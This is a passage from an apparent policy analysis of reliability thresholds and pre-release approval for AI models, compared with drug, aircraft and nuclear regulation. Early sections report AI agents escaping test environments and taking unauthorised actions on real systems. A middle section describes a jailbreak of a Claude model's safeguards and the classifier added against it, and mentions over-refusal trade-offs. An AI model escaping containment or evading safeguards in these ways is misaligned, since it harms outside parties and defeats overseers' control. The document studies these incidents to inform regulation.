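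The false murder tip that Philadelphia's police received, one of these cases, came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that had been on sale since October 2025. Approval before sale would have come nine months before the tip, and would have prevented it only if the tests had exposed the problem and Anthropic had then fixed or withdrawn the model. A rule that covered only the largest models might not have applied to Haiku.

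### What a rule at the point of sale leaves out

These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders as soon as it has tools and an internet connection, which may be months before its first sale. If a law forbids only the sale of unreliable models, the developer can keep testing a rejected model, use it to write software or do research, and even profit from it by using it to build better products. A long approval process would extend the time when only the developer has access to its newest model.

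Requiring more testing could add to the danger. As the previous section showed, a developer needs about three million runs without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate below one in a million. If an agent interfered with a real system once in every 100,000 runs, that many runs would cause about 30 incidents. Evaluators also sometimes weaken a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so the version they test may be more dangerous than any version customers would use. Pan and colleagues mention evaluations in which agents affected real systems while safeguards were reduced or switched off.

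This is a reason to regulate how developers test models rather than to test less. A rule could require them to cut the test environment off from the internet unless the test needs a connection, have people or software watch for escapes, and stop all the agents if one gets out. An inspector could check these precautions before the first run. The tests would be somewhat less realistic, because an agent may behave differently when it can't reach real websites, so some evidence would have to come from a cautious release to customers.

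Lawmakers can also make a rule apply earlier, as AB 1 would by covering internal use. Internal use would probably need a different threshold. A developer's staff can watch an agent closely and shut it down, so they might tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable for an airline's customers. But the developer may also give its agents access to model weights, research computers and monitoring systems, where one failure could do more damage than thousands of wrong airline fares.

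A condition on sale could still influence behaviour before the sale if the regulator took earlier incidents into account. A developer would spend more on preventing escapes if it expected an escape during testing to delay a profitable launch. As with damages for near misses, the regulator would have to punish concealment and perhaps treat prompt reports leniently.

A financial rule avoids much of this problem because it can apply whenever a model harms someone, whether the model has been sold or not. Under strict liability, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face for any damage from a test, just as it would for damage from a product. Liability therefore suits in-house accidents better than sales approval does, except when the damage is too large for the developer to pay for.

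### Why incident reports give no failure rate

The incidents of 2026 show that certain failures can happen, but not how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, but nobody has recorded how many tasks the users gave their agents. If they gave ten million tasks, the reports amount to one per 2,800 tasks, and if they gave ten billion, one per 2.8 million.

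Of the collection's 3,607 reports, 121 (3.4 per cent) describe severe harm. The share among all failures may be lower, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a clumsy sentence. The reports come largely from sites that programmers use, so they probably include too few failures from schools, shops and hospitals. They are also unverified, and a language model sorted them into categories.

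Comparisons between companies are just as uncertain. A developer that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't look. Popular models will also attract more reports than obscure ones with the same failure rate. A regulator that refused approval to the developer with the most published incidents might punish the most honest company or the one with the most customers.

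Pan and colleagues recommend registries that publish incident reports alongside figures for how much people use each system, such as hours of work or number of tool uses. Developers already count much of this for billing. A law could require them to report, for each model, the number of agent jobs in a quarter and the number that led to unauthorised actions, with separate figures for customers, testing and other in-house work. Ten known cases in five million jobs would mean a rate of at least one in 500,000. The true rate would be higher if some cases went unnoticed, so the regulator would also need to know how the developer had searched for them.

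## Rules already in force that tie release to tests or risk limits

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China must first test it against numerical pass marks. At least 90 per cent of its sampled answers must be acceptable, meaning that they obey China's content rules. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it is supposed to answer. This is the closest working example of a reliability threshold, although an answer can obey the content rules and still be wrong. The European Union makes release depend on risk limits that developers write themselves. American state laws set no limit. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two leading models, although the government had published no standard for them to meet.

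### China's pass marks

The figures come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued as TC260-003. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025 as national standard GB/T 45654-2025 and kept the same pass marks.

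Both documents list 31 risks. Eight concern forbidden content, such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, are listed for services with higher safety needs, such as medical information. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks.

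The company builds three banks of questions and tests the model on a random sample from each.

| Questions | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| That the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| That the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The first bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 forbidden-content and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the others. These minimums total 1,130, so the company chooses the subjects of the other 870. People mark one sample of 1,000 answers, and software marks further samples using keywords or a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories). The company should update the bank every month.

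Training data must also meet pass marks. At least 96 per cent of items must be acceptable when people check 4,000 chosen at random, and at least 98 per cent when software checks a tenth of all the data.

These tests take little work because the limits are lenient. If a person needs five minutes to check each of the 1,600 answers and 4,000 training items, the work takes about 470 hours, or three months for one employee. Confirming a limit of one unacceptable answer in 1,000 would take about 3,000 questions, more than the smallest permitted bank contains.

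The tests are also weak evidence that a model meets even a 10 per cent limit, because the company compares its sample directly with the pass mark and makes no allowance for sampling error. A model that gives unacceptable answers 11 per cent of the time has about a one-in-six chance of passing with a sample of 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 10 per cent, an evaluator could accept only about 84 bad answers, but the standard allows 100. The refusal tests use smaller samples and are less precise, so a model that wrongly refuses 6 per cent of questions would pass more than a quarter of the time.

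The company also writes the test questions. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but a final test that reuses the same questions will make the model look better than it is.

The 90 per cent mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can do very badly on one of them and still pass. If 20 of the 2,000 questions are about privacy and the model gets every one wrong, it loses only one percentage point. The average is also a poor measure of ordinary use, because the questions are about sensitive subjects. If one customer request in 1,000 touches on such a subject, a model exactly at the limit would give an unacceptable answer to about one request in 10,000.

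### Content more than truth

An airline's chatbot that invented a fare would usually pass the Chinese test, because a wrong fare isn't one of the risks listed for an ordinary service. The list does include "false and harmful information", but it appears alongside terrorism and ethnic hatred, which suggests the drafters didn't mean mistakes about ticket prices.

Both documents do require companies to use technical measures to reduce errors and make answers more helpful. But under the assessment method in the 2025 standard, the assessor only checks that the company's technical plans include such measures, so a company could meet this requirement with a model that was wrong a third of the time.

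Draft rules published by China's internet regulator in April 2023 would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. No language model could have met that requirement if officials had applied it literally. Under the final rules, issued that July, companies must only take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability. Officials later set numerical limits for content they found easier to define.

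The refusal tests are the best part of the design, because the 5 per cent limit on needless refusals stops a model from passing by refusing everything. However, the questions a model must answer are mainly about subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, and about gender, age, occupation and health. A model could therefore pass even if it refused to help with tax returns or programming.

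Catastrophic risks get much less attention. TC260 tells companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these.

### How registration controls release

The company can test the service itself or hire another organisation. If it runs the test itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report. The company submits the report when it files the service with the authorities. According to SESEC, a European standards project in China, TC260-003 sets the standard for the security assessment that the 2023 rules require.

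An application can still proceed if a model misses a pass mark. Under the 2024 document, a company can report that it does not conform to a requirement, describe its work so far, and explain how it plans to comply. It then concludes in its report that it has "partially" met the requirements. It can also use a different safeguard if it proves that the effect is the same. The 2025 standard puts the 90 per cent mark in its main text but moves the sample sizes and refusal marks to an appendix labelled "for reference". Officials can therefore accept a model that falls short, or ask for more.

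Companies must file if their public service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of computing power. A company that builds on another's model must use one already filed and register its own product with the local internet office. Every live product must display its model's name and a filing or registration number. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says the regulator may take down public services that have not filed, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content.

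By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and local offices had registered another 955 products built on filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Filed services had numbered 64 at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in *China Daily*, and 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). About 50 services a month completed filing in the first ten months of 2026.

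A numerical test before release is therefore feasible on a large scale, at least with a 10 per cent limit. These totals do not show how strict the test is. The regulator's announcement omits the number of applications that failed or that companies withdrew, so the 1,245 approvals could have come from 1,300 applications or from 5,000. It also omits the approved services' scores, which would show whether most models barely pass or exceed 99 per cent.

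Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard. Their engineers know which tests are practical, but the companies also benefit from a pass mark that their own products can meet. In the introduction to their English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, Georgetown University researchers doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after each "important" update, so how often companies reassess their models depends on which updates they consider important.

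### Limits that European developers write themselves

The European Union's AI Act has no pass mark for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that could spread across the European market, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can add models that used less. Since August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had four main duties:

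- to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce the systemic risks
- to report serious incidents
- to protect the model against theft and other security threats

The law does not specify how much risk may remain, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice leaves that decision to the developer. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission and published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the Code is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

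The Code requires signatories to consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. For each danger, a developer usually goes through these steps:

1. It defines measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached.
2. It explains how it will use those levels to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that is a reasonable way to decide.
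3. It evaluates the model and works out which level applies, leaving a margin for error.
4. It goes ahead only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable.

A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards, limit access or keep the model off the market. Release therefore depends on the risk being acceptable, but two developers can set very different thresholds for that. For example, a model might raise novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task from 10 to 25 per cent. A developer that requires extra safeguards when a model doubles the success rate would have to add them, but one that set its threshold at a 50 per cent success rate could release the same model unchanged.

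The developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The developer does not have to wait for an answer, so the Commission would normally act only after the model was on sale.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

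These powers make it risky for a developer to set itself a very lax limit, because the Commission could argue that the limit does not satisfy the law. But the law contains no figure to support that argument, and the developer would usually know more about the model. The arrangement should work better once the Commission can compare several companies' reports and ask why one accepts a risk that the others do not. A developer can also choose not to sell a model in Europe, as some have done.

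### Accuracy in high-risk uses

A separate part of the AI Act does require accuracy from finished systems that the Act treats as high-risk, such as those used to choose job applicants, to judge whether someone can repay a loan, or in some medical devices. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lives. The company that sells a system must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how the company measured that accuracy.

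The Act doesn't define "appropriate" with a number because the uses differ so much. Technical standards could eventually set figures for particular products. Even without those figures, the duty to publish accuracy would help buyers compare products and hold sellers to their claims.

This duty applies to the finished system, which is a suitable way to address everyday errors, but it does not cover most everyday uses. An airline's customer service chatbot is normally not high-risk, so this part of the Act would not require its makers to ensure that it quotes the right fare.

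Companies do not yet have to comply with the EU's high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force that July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. Europe's only general accuracy requirement for AI has therefore not yet produced any evidence about whether such a requirement works.

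### American transparency laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

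A developer can break this law by ignoring its own framework or by making false statements about its risks. Releasing a model that is too dangerous is not a violation if the framework allows it, so the state can't enforce a limit on how often the model may help an attacker unless the framework sets one.

New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws without a threshold. The New York legislature's original bill would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban. California had dropped a similar condition after the veto of SB 1047, though both states kept the requirement to publish.

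Publication is still useful to a legislature that might want a threshold later, because it gives officials a record of what developers measure and which incidents occur. It also burdens developers much less than a test they could fail. But its effect on reliability depends on customers, journalists or regulators reacting to what they read.

### The export controls of June 2026

The federal government went much further in June 2026, using a law that Congress had not written for AI safety. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

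In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that, effective immediately, it needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this an unprecedented use of export controls. Anthropic announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was switching both models off for all customers to make sure it complied. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A US official confirmed to reporters that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

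In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to Reuters' report by Freifeld (2026), *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, prompted the letter. According to Anthropic, the method got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

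Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. It gave the same tasks to less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. They found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It also argued that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that recalling models over a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

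The two sides were in effect applying different thresholds. Anthropic's results would have been a good reason to keep Fable on sale under a rule that compared it with models already on the market, but Fable and every other frontier model would have failed a rule that allowed no bypass at all. The government could also have reasoned that one small flaw in the safeguards made larger ones more likely, and that the model behind them was unusually dangerous. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern. But the order had not been made public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared, and most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its products back on sale.

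### How the controls ended

Within days, a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries (ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026)). A customer with employees in Canada sued, claiming that the government had exceeded its powers. The claim was plausible because the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access was still before Congress.

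On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos again, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). More than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before Fable. That makes sense if the government was judging the users as well as the model, since it knew who these organisations were but could not know who might use Fable.

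Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the method in Amazon's report, and it blocks the method in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable went back on sale the next day.

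Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The evaluators will be able to work with Anthropic's staff to test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, which began on the same day as the partial release of Mythos, followed a similar pattern. The episode helped make government testing a normal step before a major launch for these two companies, although Congress had passed no approval rule.

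The government had shown that it could get a model off the market within hours, but not that it could do so fairly or predictably. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, so the company had to work out from other evidence what it needed to fix. Anthropic also had a history of disputes with the administration. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. With no published standard, outsiders could not easily tell whether the government would have treated another company's model the same way.

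Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases under a transparent law. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun to draft a common way to score jailbreaks. The proposed score has four parts: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's method would score low on the first part if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The score would make arguments like the one in June more precise, but a regulator would still have to choose the score at which a model must come off the market.

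### Costs and effects

The clearest harm from the June order was that almost all users of both models lost access for at least two weeks. Anthropic had described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company's announcements and the government's letters, as reported, include no estimate of lost sales, disrupted work, or attacks that the order might have prevented. The security benefit was probably small if the bypass offered nothing that people couldn't get from other models, but it could have been large if the bypass would have led to a more serious one.

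The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set Fable's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it accepted more of these errors to stop one method of attack. The company did not say in its announcement how many more. A limit on needless refusals, like China's, would have made it measure that number, though 5 per cent might be too strict for a model with dangerous hacking skills.

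The effect of China's rule on reliability is harder to judge, because the published filing totals don't show it. Researchers could test models just before their developers prepared them for filing and again just after approval. They would need to count factual errors and needless refusals as well as forbidden content, since a company under pressure to reduce one might let the others increase. They could also compare the service that Chinese customers use with a downloadable version of the same model, to find out how much of the improvement comes from filters around the model. These comparisons would be most informative for models that scored close to 90 per cent, because the rule probably changed little for models that would have passed easily without it.

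Researchers in Europe would have to separate the Code's effect from what developers were already doing. Three months before the Code appeared, OpenAI published a version of its Preparedness Framework that tied safeguards to levels of capability. A delayed launch or an extra safeguard would be better evidence of the Code's effect than a new document, especially if the developer's records showed that its European limit was the reason. The Commission can ask for such records, but outside researchers usually can't.

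## What drug, aircraft, nuclear and vehicle approval shows

AI rules are too new to show whether a threshold makes products more reliable, but other industries have decades of experience with approval before sale. Approval has exposed products that didn't work and has probably prevented disasters, but it has also kept useful products from people who needed them.

| Product | What the maker must show | Main evidence |
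|---|---|---|
| New drugs (US) | The drug is safe and works for its stated use | Clinical trials |
| High-risk medical devices (US) | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | Tests, usually including clinical data |
| Airliners | Each catastrophic fault is rarer than one in a billion flight hours | Design analysis and development records |
| Nuclear reactors (US) | The design meets engineering rules, with numerical goals behind them | Safety analysis and inspection |
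| Self-driving cars (UK) | The car is at least as safe as a careful and competent driver | Details left to later rules |

Only the aircraft and nuclear rules involve a maximum failure rate. Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks, as the FRONTIER Act would, so they may approve a cancer drug with side effects they would never accept in a headache pill.

### Drugs

Since 1938, American companies have had to show that a new drug is safe. Congress imposed the requirement after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people. In 1962, Congress also required proof that the drug works and barred its sale until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. Previously, an application took effect automatically unless the agency intervened.

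The clearest benefit came from applying the new standard to old drugs. Thirty panels of experts reviewed about 3,400 products that had passed only a safety review, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. The agency concluded that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. These drugs had stayed on the market despite years of use by doctors and patients. Most of the AI bills resemble the 1938 law because they cover severe harm but not whether the product works.

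Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, is weaker evidence for the 1962 law than people often think. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market under the old rules. The FDA still identified 17 American cases, because the company had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients before getting a decision. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the tests required after 1962 might have missed the danger. Approval of AI models would have similar gaps, since a model can do harm before it is sold and a standard test can miss a rare failure.

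*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) gives the best-known estimate of what the 1962 law cost. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a model that predicted the number of new drugs each year from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the law. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

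The model uses only 15 years of data, and new drug introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's comparison with Britain is more persuasive because it points to a cause that affected America more than Britain. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

A bigger difficulty is deciding how many of the missing drugs would have worked. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, calls this perhaps the greatest challenge Peltzman faced. Peltzman checked drug ratings by the American Medical Association and found that ineffective drugs made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it. The FDA's review suggests the opposite. If a third of the 41 drugs expected each year had been useless, about 27 would have been useful. Even if all 16 drugs that companies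 introduced each year worked, patients would still have lost about 11 useful ones a year. The law could therefore have removed many ineffective drugs and still deprived patients of many useful ones.

Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, replies that such calculations leave out how the regulator helps the industry. If buyers can't tell good drugs from bad, they won't pay the full value of a good one, and companies have less reason to develop it. Certification solves this problem and may encourage innovation. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that companies learned much of what they know about drugs because they had to produce evidence to enter the market. Both arguments apply to AI products whose mistakes customers can't see, provided the tests are good enough to trust.

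### Faster approval, and one bad drug

A 1992 law let drug companies pay fees in return for faster decisions, which gave economists another chance to measure the harm from delays. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs the FDA approved and later withdrew caused the loss of at most 56,000 years.

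That upper limit was probably too low. Such data come from reports that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. Reports attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004. In a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, Graham and colleagues compared the medical records of patients who took different painkillers and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States. If 44 per cent were fatal, as their data suggest, between 39,000 and 62,000 people died. At about 16 years of life lost per death, the loss would be at least twice the total benefit that Philipson and colleagues found.

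An FDA official dismissed the estimate as a mathematical model built on assumptions, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. Still, the case shows that one mistake about a very popular product can outweigh years of good decisions, and a frontier model may have far more users than any painkiller.

The drug threshold has also changed over time. According to *Review of Evidence Supporting 2022 US Food and Drug Administration Drug Approvals*, 65 per cent of approvals in 2022 were each based on a single study, up from 20 per cent in 2016. The FDA often accepts a substitute measure, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer, and asks the company for further studies. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a check on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 31 per cent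 of their commitments to do such studies. An AI regulator that approved models early on condition of later testing would need to be ready to withdraw approval if companies didn't complete the tests.

### Testing and waiting in line

Bringing a new drug to market costs more than $1.5 billion, including the cost of drugs that fail, according to *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (Hemphill and Sampat, 2025). Companies would do some of this research even if no law required it. Trials also use up patent protection. A company that received a 17-year patent in 1970 and finished its trials in 1975 had only 12 years left to recover its costs. Congress responded in 1984 by restoring the time spent in government review and half the time spent in trials, up to a limit.

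An AI developer has less time to sell its product than a drug company does. If a model earns most of its money in the year before its successor appears, a three-month review costs the developer about a quarter of those earnings. The same review would take up about 2 per cent of the 12 years left on the drug patent.

Some of the waiting produces no evidence. Mulligan describes the queue for generic drugs, which are copies of medicines that the FDA has already found effective. In 2015, the median application took 42 months. Patients and insurers paid more because of the wait, since generics sold for 6 per cent less than the brand when one was approved and 48 per cent less when two were. After the FDA gave competition more priority in 2017, monthly approvals rose from 54 to 73. A regulator can therefore shorten some delays by hiring reviewers and setting deadlines, without accepting weaker evidence.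 China similarly reformed drug approval in 2015 to clear a backlog, and Jia, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Regulation for Innovation*, use that reform as evidence that better regulation can encourage new drugs.

Unclear rules also delay approval. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first medical device of a new kind spent 34 per cent longer in approval than the next one, an extra 7.2 months. Fierce Biotech's report on the study puts the cost of the delay at $6.7 million, on top of an average $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market. Smaller private companies made 14 per cent of the follow-on devices but only 7 per cent of the first ones.

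In an earlier version of the paper, covering 1977 to 2007, Stern found that a device's technical novelty had little to do with the wait for approval. Uncertainty about procedure mattered much more, and approval times for later devices fell by about 40 per cent when the FDA spelled out what an application should contain. The kind of AI vetting that began in 2026 is open to the same delays. After the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes, the Cato Institute complained that no one knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Stern's evidence suggests that publishing the required tests could save months without changing the pass mark.

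Economists disagree about whether medical device makers do too much testing. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compares the United States with Europe, which has had looser rules. It finds that without the information from required tests, fear of bad products would shut down the market. It also finds that American requirements were close to the best level, and that Europe could have gained 20 per cent more value from its devices by testing more. The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators* estimates that looser rules for 2,500 types of moderate-risk device could be worth up to $55 billion a year, and reports that deregulation can improve safety. The findings are compatible if testing is more valuable for dangerous devices than for moderately risky ones. An AI rule that required the same review for a travel assistant and a model with advanced biological knowledge would probably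 test at least one of them too much or too little.

### Aircraft

Regulators derived aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave a target of one in ten million for all such faults together. They then assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible faults that could destroy it, and divided the target equally among them. The limit therefore applies to each fault, and the risk for the whole aircraft may be 100 times the limit.

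Engineers show that an airliner meets the limit by calculating how failures of its parts could combine, rather than by flying it for billions of hours. Suppose two separate systems can each control the rudder, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in ten billion, well inside the limit. About 300,000 hours of testing without a failure would support the figure for each system, while testing the one-in-a-billion limit directly would take three billion hours.

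This reasoning doesn't work for software, because two copies of a program will make the same mistake. Aviation regulators instead check how the company developed the software. For the most critical programs, the usual standard has 71 objectives, including tracing the code to written requirements and testing every decision in it. Nobody assigns the finished program a failure rate. An AI developer could check the ordinary software around a model in the same way. But nobody can trace a model's billions of learned numbers to written requirements, so the model itself would lack the most important evidence used in aviation.

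Flying has become very safe. For almost sixteen years after February 2009, no large US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. Certification is only part of the reason. Pilot training, air traffic control and the investigation of every serious accident also contributed. Certification is also slow. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that approving a new type of aircraft typically takes five to nine years, and an AI developer would replace its model many times in that period.

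The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, showed how a manufacturer can avoid a strict limit without openly breaking it. Boeing had added software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. It assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, so it classified the fault in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. The limit for a major fault is one in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times looser than the limit for a catastrophic one.

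Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and some FAA officials did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful late in development. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

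AI safety frameworks give developers similar discretion. A developer that decides its model is just below a dangerous level of capability avoids the safeguards that apply above it. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying grew safer, so the 737 MAX case doesn't prove that governments should do all the checking themselves. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over the employees who carry it out. For AI, the regulator should at least decide for itself how severe a failure would be, and reassess that whenever the developer changes the model.

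### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, three decades after the first commercial reactors. One goal is that, for people living near a plant, the yearly risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of their risk from all other accidents. That limit is about one in two million. The Commission uses the goals to judge its own rules, while each plant must meet detailed engineering requirements. It chose this arrangement partly because estimates of rare accidents were uncertain, and AI regulators would have the same reason to choose it.

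Experience gives some reason for caution about the estimates. The cores of at least five commercial reactors have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, compared with the American goal of less than one per 10,000. The comparison is rough, because American regulators would not have licensed Chernobyl's design. Three of the five melted after a single tsunami disabled backup systems that were supposed to protect them separately.

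Safety rules made reactors more expensive, but researchers dispute by how much. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cost a median of 2.8 times as much as those finished earlier. Stricter regulation after the accident is a likely cause. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributed 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Some of that work was a response to safety rules and some was the result of poor management, so neither accounts for the whole 72 per cent.

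The cost of building nuclear reactors in South Korea fell by about half over several decades, which suggests that a country can license reactors without making them ever more expensive. Korea built the same designs repeatedly, so its engineers and regulators did not have to start again each time. However, investigators later discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts.

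The harm from a strict nuclear rule also depends on what people use instead. Coal kills roughly 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power kills about 0.03, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. A rule that prevents a reactor accident but leads a country to burn more coal could easily increase deaths.

### Self-driving cars

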